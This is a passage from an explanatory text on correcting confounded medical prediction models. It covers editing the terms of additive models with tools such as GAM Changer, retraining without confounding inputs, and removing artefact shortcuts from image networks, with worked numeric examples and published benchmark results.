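where $\delta_S$ is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients who are alike on $S$, and $\tau_S$ is the average treatment effect for the same patients after adjusting for every recorded variable. The remainder $b_S$ is the confounding that adjustment for $S$ alone leaves behind.

In the table of severe and mild cases, intensive care appears to raise the risk of death by 2.9 percentage points without adjustment. After adjustment for severity, it lowers the risk by an average of 12.5 points. The confounding is therefore 2.9 − (−12.5) = 15.4 points, all of it attributed to severity because that is the only variable. With 17 variables, there are 131,072 possible sets of variables to adjust for, so the researchers evaluate a sample of them, using a pretrained tabular model that does not need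 retraining for each set.

In simulated data with 17 variables, the method ranked the five true confounders highest across repeated runs. Variables that affected only treatment or only the outcome scored near zero. So did the variables in an HIV trial, as expected, because treatment was assigned at random. In a study of intensive care patients where the treatment was a catheter threaded into the heart to measure pressure, illness severity was among the top confounders, and patient ID number scored close to zero. These results are plausible, but nobody knows the correct ranking for real patients.

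A variable with a value near zero may still be unsafe to drop, because its effects in different sets can cancel out. The method also treats the full set of recorded variables as sufficient. If the invented hospital had never recorded severity, ConfoundingSHAP would divide the wrong total among the remaining variables without any sign that one was missing.

Sensitivity analysis is more useful in that situation because it estimates how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to change the conclusion. In the asthma hospital, asthmatics have a death rate 3.8 percentage points lower than other patients. If staff tell a developer that the share receiving intensive care is about 80 points higher among asthmatics, the omitted-variable formula gives a threshold of 3.8 / 0.8 = 4.75 points. Intensive care that lowers the risk of death by more than this would hide a harmful effect of asthma. Doctors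 can judge whether a benefit that large is realistic, although their answer does not supply the missing data.

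## Editing, retraining and other corrections

If nobody recorded the missing variable, a developer cannot add it but can still change how the model uses the proxy. In an additive model, the developer can do this by hand, one term at a time. Image networks have no readable terms, so developers retrain them or alter their internal features.

### Deleting or redrawing a term

Caruana and colleagues suggest two ways to correct the asthma term in their 2015 pneumonia model. A developer can delete the term, which sets its contribution to zero for every patient, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

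Suppose the fitted asthma term is −0.4, the baseline score is −2.197 and an asthmatic's other terms add up to zero:

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as fitted | −2.597 | 6.9% |
| 0, deleted | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| +0.4, redrawn | −1.797 | 14.2% |

Redrawing the term doubles this patient's predicted risk but changes few admission decisions. If the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 1%, the edit changes the decision only for asthmatics whose other findings give a risk between about 0.7% and 1.5%.

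Deleting a term is easier to defend than redrawing it because the developer doesn't have to choose a new value, but the correction may be too small. In the invented asthma hospital, deleting the asthma term from a model with no other inputs would raise asthmatics' predicted risk from 7.4% to the average of 10.8%, but their risk without intensive care was 20%. To redraw the term accurately, a developer needs an estimate of the risk without intensive care. If the records don't include level of care, that estimate has to come from doctors or another study.

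An edit can also compensate for a gap in the data, such as the missing normal heart rates in the pneumonia records, which the database codes as 0. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) proposes editing the heart-rate curve between 38 and 125 so that the risk there is similar to what the model learned for 0. The edit changes almost no predictions for the original test patients, since hardly any of them have a value in that range, but it would affect predictions at a hospital that recorded normal heart rates as measured. According to the paper, such an edit can make a model more accurate in use even if the original test data do not show the improvement.

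### Editing curves with GAM Changer

A doctor who spots a misleading curve usually can't write the code to change it. *GAM Changer* (2021) introduced, as ongoing work, an open-source tool of the same name that lets users edit an additive model's curves in a web browser. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues describe a later version and how doctors and data scientists used it.

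The user selects part of a curve and chooses a tool. One tool draws a straight line across the selection, another sets the whole selection to the value at its left or right edge, and a third deletes the effect. The monotonicity tool changes the curve as little as possible to make it only rise or only fall. Suppose the scores of four neighbouring steps are 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40, with equal numbers of patients in each. The monotonicity tool averages the two steps that are out of order, which gives 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. The straight-line tool would give 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40.

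The tool also has several safeguards:

- One panel recalculates the model's performance after each edit, for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a subgroup such as women.
- Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone else, so a user can see, for example, that an edit for very old patients mostly affects women.
- A history records every edit with a time and a note, and lets the user undo it.
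- Users must review and confirm all their edits before they can save the model.

A doctor on the research team used GAM Changer to edit a model of sepsis in 26,564 children. The model was trained to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so its curves describe doctors' decisions, although the paper describes one curve's scale as the risk of dying from sepsis. Predicted risk dipped slightly between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, so some children's sepsis treatment began too late to count in the training label. The team's doctor flattened the dip because it might make children with these temperatures look healthier than they were.

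The team used the monotonicity tool for breathing rate instead of a straight line, which would have removed a useful plateau. Predicted risk was roughly flat between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal, a range common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably do not need sepsis treatment.

The doctor raised the scores of all children whose blood pressure was more than 15 points below normal. Most readings more than 20 points below normal were probably errors, and only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the tool had such a reading. The doctor would rather have false alarms for these children than risk missing a case of sepsis.

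Wang and colleagues also edited the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. They deleted the asthma term, which they call a conservative step because asthma may actually raise the risk. They also removed a sharp drop in risk above the age of 100 by giving those patients the same score as slightly younger ones. The second edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and lowered accuracy by only 0.0004, because the edited model put two patients who survived in the high-risk group. However, 28 patients are too few to show whether the original curve was right.

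The case for these edits is based on clinical knowledge rather than on patient outcomes at a hospital that used an edited model. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model for use.

The researchers also asked seven data scientists to try the tool for about an hour each. All seven already built additive models for work, but only two worked in health care. They edited a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tool 6.14 on average for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. These ratings don't measure whether the edits improve models. The closest evidence of improvement is one participant's report that removing small bumps and making curves monotonic had improved the accuracy of models in use at work.

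### Deleting a term is different from dropping the input

Deleting a term after training leaves the other terms unchanged. If a developer instead drops the input before training, the new model can use correlated inputs to recover part of the same pattern. In the pneumonia data, for example, a model trained without the asthma input could use wheezing, which is common in asthma and is another of the 46 inputs.

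Suppose that wheezing raises the risk of death by 2 percentage points, and that asthma appears to lower it by 4 because of better care. Half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. By the omitted-variable formula, a linear model without asthma gives wheezing an effect of 2 + (−4 × 0.45) = 0.2 points. If patients with neither condition have a 10% risk, the predictions are:

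| Patient | Original model | Asthma effect removed after training | Retrained without the asthma input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| Asthma only | 6% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Wheezing only | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 9.8% |

Dropping the asthma input raises the predicted risk for asthmatics who wheeze, but by less than removing the asthma effect after training does. It also wrongly lowers the predicted risk for patients who wheeze but don't have asthma, because so many other wheezing patients received extra care.

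Other inputs can reveal asthma even more precisely. If the pneumonia model includes a count of the patient's diseases, and every disease counted is also a separate input, subtracting the other diseases from the count shows whether the patient has asthma. A linear model without the asthma input could then reproduce the original asthma weight exactly. Developers can check for this problem by training a model to predict asthma from the remaining inputs.

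Deleting the asthma term after training does not always fully correct the model. Correlated inputs can share an effect in the original model, so the wheezing term may already include part of the benefit of the care asthmatics receive. The developer also has to edit any pair term that includes asthma.

### Repairs for the 1990s neural network

The original pneumonia network had no asthma term that its developers could delete. Caruana and colleagues list three ways the developers could have repaired it: training it without the asthma input, training it without asthmatic patients, or relabeling every asthmatic patient as having died.

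Leaving out the asthmatic patients would have avoided the wheezing problem. In the example above, a model fitted only to patients without asthma predicts 12% for those who wheeze and 10% for the others, the same as after removing the asthma effect. But such a model cannot account for any extra danger from asthma. The developers would also have to remove the asthma input. If it were zero for every training patient, the network could not learn its effect, and predictions for new asthmatics could depend on the network's random starting weights.

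Changing the labels counts the need for intensive care as a death. In the invented asthma hospital, recorded deaths would rise from 1,082 to 2,008, and a model with asthma as an input would predict a risk close to 100% for every asthmatic. This would get asthmatics admitted, but the predictions would be useless for comparing one asthmatic with another or for forecasting deaths.

In his 2017 conference abstract, Caruana wrote that removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease from the data cannot solve the problem, but he gave no figures to support this claim. He recommended keeping the variables in a readable model that people can edit. His claim can be reconciled with the 2015 list, which covers ways to stop the network from predicting a lower risk for asthmatics. Dropping the asthma input could achieve this while leaving the pattern in the rest of the model. How much of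 the pattern remains depends on how well the other inputs identify asthmatics, and neither publication reports this for the pneumonia data.

### Three ways to correct an image network

For images, a developer can start by rebalancing the training data. Suppose 10,000 chest X-rays include 4,750 men with fluid around the lungs, 250 men without it, 250 women with it and 4,750 women without it. A network could predict fluid for every man and no woman, and be right 95% of the time. If the developer includes each image from the two small groups 19 times, a patient's sex no longer helps to predict the label. The network may then memorise the repeated images, since only 500 of them are different. A developer can also weaken such an association by adding edited images, as Cooke and colleagues did with RoentMod.

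**Explanation-guided retraining** penalises the network for paying attention to a marked region. The developer marks the pixels of the artefact, such as a ruler, and adds a penalty to the usual training error. A common form is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(m_i \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, $\partial s / \partial x_i$ is the gradient of the score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method cannot correct a difference in brightness across the whole image, because there is no separate region to mark. The score can also depend on an artefact even where the gradient is small, as with the bright marker in the section on heat maps.

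Developers can also **suppress an internal direction**. They collect images with and without the artefact and fit a linear classifier that separates the network's internal features for the two sets. The classifier's weights give a direction $h$, scaled to length 1, that represents the artefact. The simplest correction removes the part of an image's features $a$ that lies along this direction:

$$a' = a - (h \cdot a)\,h$$

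If the artefact affects only the second of two features, the artefact direction $h$ is (0, 1), and removing it changes an image with features (2, 1) to (2, 0). If the estimated direction is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same image becomes (0.8, −0.6). The first feature, which might represent disease, loses more than half of its value, an effect researchers call collateral damage.

### Results with inserted artefacts

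Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, tested these methods on photographs of skin lesions, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Real artefacts in the images included plasters beside harmless lesions, and pacemakers, which were more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts. To measure the corrections precisely, the researchers also added a black circle (like the view through a microscope) to images of melanoma, a timestamp to images of gut disease, and extra brightness to X-rays of enlarged hearts.

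They then tested a standard network, ResNet-50, on images without the artefact and on images with the artefact in every class. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with the artefact:

| Correction | Skin lesions | Gut images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
| Penalise attention to the marked region | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | – |
| Penalise sensitivity to the artefact's direction | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
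| Remove the direction from every image | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Remove it only when the artefact seems present | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

Penalising sensitivity to the direction during retraining gave the best results in all three tests and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most one percentage point. Removing the direction without retraining lowered it by 5, 14 and 9 points. Pahde and colleagues write that all the methods maintained high accuracy on clean images, which overstates the result for removal without retraining. Removing the direction only from images that seemed to contain the artefact avoided the loss.

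The researchers also used heat maps to measure how much of each prediction came from the artefact. Penalising attention to the marked region raised accuracy on skin images with the artefact from 0.28 to 0.51, but the artefact's share in the heat maps fell only from 55% to 53%. Even the best method left the share at 42%. A developer who judged the corrections by heat maps alone would have greatly underestimated their effect. The model's sensitivity to the artefact's direction fell almost to zero with the best method, but this is weaker evidence because the retraining penalised that sensitivity.

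These methods require the developer to find and label images with the artefact. Pahde and colleagues reduce this work by ranking images according to how strongly their features point in the artefact's direction. The highest-ranked images included rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels. Heat maps can help to mark the artefact's location, although for the black circle they highlighted only the border. Experts still have to decide which features the network should ignore. The figures in the table come from artefacts that the researchers added themselves, so they knew exactly which images contained one. Correcting for a real pacemaker or scanner would probably be harder.

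### Separating the disease from the confounder

In their benchmark of February 2026, Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with methods that separate information about the disease from information about a known confounder. They used three datasets:

- CheXpert chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the confounder
- OCT scans of the retina, with deposits called drusen as the label and an artificial change to the image as the confounder
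- images of handwritten digits, with thick or thin writing as the confounder

In each training set, the label and the confounder matched in 95% of images.

Most of the networks reduced each image to four numbers, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the confounder. During training, a penalty discouraged any statistical relationship between the two pairs. The researchers tried distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy as measures of this relationship. They also tried adversarial training, in which they trained a second classifier to predict the confounder from the network's features and trained the network to make that classifier fail.

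They tested every network on the dataset's original test images, on a balanced selection in which the label and confounder were unrelated, and on an inverted selection in which the training association was reversed. These are the AUCs for the medical datasets:

| Method | X-rays, original | X-rays, inverted | Retina, original | Retina, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
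| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. On the retinal scans, the combination did better than rebalancing alone, whose results varied a lot between training runs. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was just as good, because the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is much smaller than the variation between runs. Maximum mean discrepancy made the network worse on the original X-rays and barely improved it on the inverted ones.

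Some methods took much longer to train than others. On the X-rays, mutual information took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the recommended combination and 2 minutes for rebalancing. On the handwritten digits, it took more than eight hours, compared with 3 minutes for the combination.

The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the network's two numbers for the disease. It was correct for 85% of patients with the uncorrected network, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combined method, where 50% is chance. Yet rebalancing and the combined method had almost the same AUC for disease, so here too a successful probe did not mean that the network relied much on the confounder.

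The corrections helped most when the label and confounder were very strongly associated in the training data. On the handwritten digits, they made little difference until the two matched in more than 85% of images, but on the X-rays several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. All the methods need a record of the confounder for each training image, and the benchmark covered only one confounder at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut after a developer removes the first.

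### Checking a correction when the test data share the confounding

Several corrections raised the AUC on the original X-rays because the researchers had created the strong association with sex only in the training data. When a hospital splits its own records into training and test sets, a confounding association usually appears in both, so a good correction can lower the test score.

The invented asthma hospital shows the problem. Consider a model with asthma as its only input, and an edited version in which asthma raises the predicted risk:

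| Model | AUC on the hospital's past records | AUC if asthmatics no longer received intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Original, asthma lowers risk | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Edited, asthma raises risk | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The corrected model scores lower on past records than the original, so a developer who kept whichever model scored better would undo the correction. But the lower score does not prove that the edit is right, because a bad edit would also lower it.

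Balanced and inverted test sets can provide better evidence for an image network. The developer can build them from the hospital's existing images if those include enough examples of the rare combinations. A high score on the inverted set alone is not enough, because a network that learned the opposite shortcut would also do well there. Müller and Berens expect a successful correction to give similar results on all three test sets.

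This works for the X-rays because how the developer selects the images does not change whether a patient has fluid around the lungs, but it does not work for the asthma model because the outcome depends on the treatment.

If the records include level of care, the developer can compare the edited model's predictions with the outcomes of similar patients who did not receive intensive care. In the invented hospital, 20 of the 100 asthmatics who did not receive it died. This suggests that deleting the asthma term, which gives a prediction of 10.8%, corrects too little for triage. The developer would still need to match patients on severity, because doctors chose who received intensive care.

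Data from another hospital can help the developer choose a new value for the asthma term if that hospital treats asthmatics differently. If it gave intensive care to 10% of asthmatics, the same share as for other patients, 18.6% of its asthmatics would die in this example, and the original model's prediction of 7.4% would be too low. If it treated asthmatics as the first hospital did, the original model would again look more accurate than the corrected one.

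A randomised trial of the edited model could show whether using it helps patients, but it would have to be very large to show this for asthmatics. If their death rate were 3% under usual care and 2% with the edited model, a trial would need about 3,800 asthmatics in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in ten pneumonia patients has asthma, that means about 76,000 patients in total, and more if the trial assigns whole hospitals to each group.

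### When the expert is wrong

Editing lets doctors correct a misleading pattern, but also lets them replace a true one with a mistaken belief. One participant in the GAM Changer study worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Another thought it more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns.

Editing a model requires judgement, and participants who agreed that a trend made sense still handled it differently. In the loan model, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little more. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway. One reasoned that other inputs already covered experience, and the other that people should not be penalised for having no debt. A third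 kept the trend, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

Medical edits can be just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who live past 100 may have genes that help them recover from pneumonia, so the drop in risk that the researchers removed from the model could be real. They removed it because, without good evidence that these patients are safer, a low prediction could deprive them of care. This is a reasonable argument for raising the score as a safety margin, but it doesn't show that the higher score is a better estimate of risk.

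Whether it is more cautious to raise or lower a predicted risk depends on the disease. Wang and colleagues accept more false alarms for sepsis, but say they would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Even in pneumonia, raising a patient's predicted risk can do harm. Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home.

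Retraining relies on expert judgement too. Most of the data scientists already changed their inputs to remove patterns they found implausible, and the participant who preferred retraining chose among models partly by whether their trends looked right. These choices can also build a mistaken belief into a model, and an auditor may find them harder to spot than an edit recorded with a date and a reason. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent harmful or malicious edits, and they call for guidelines and further research on auditing.

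Experts tend to edit only the curves that surprise them, so they are likely to leave plausible but confounded curves alone. Repeated editing can therefore make a model look more plausible without removing this confounding. Comparing the doctors' explanation of a curve with treatment records before an edit can help them discover that they are wrong. The hospital should also keep the unedited curves, because a strange dip may be the only visible sign of an unrecorded treatment.
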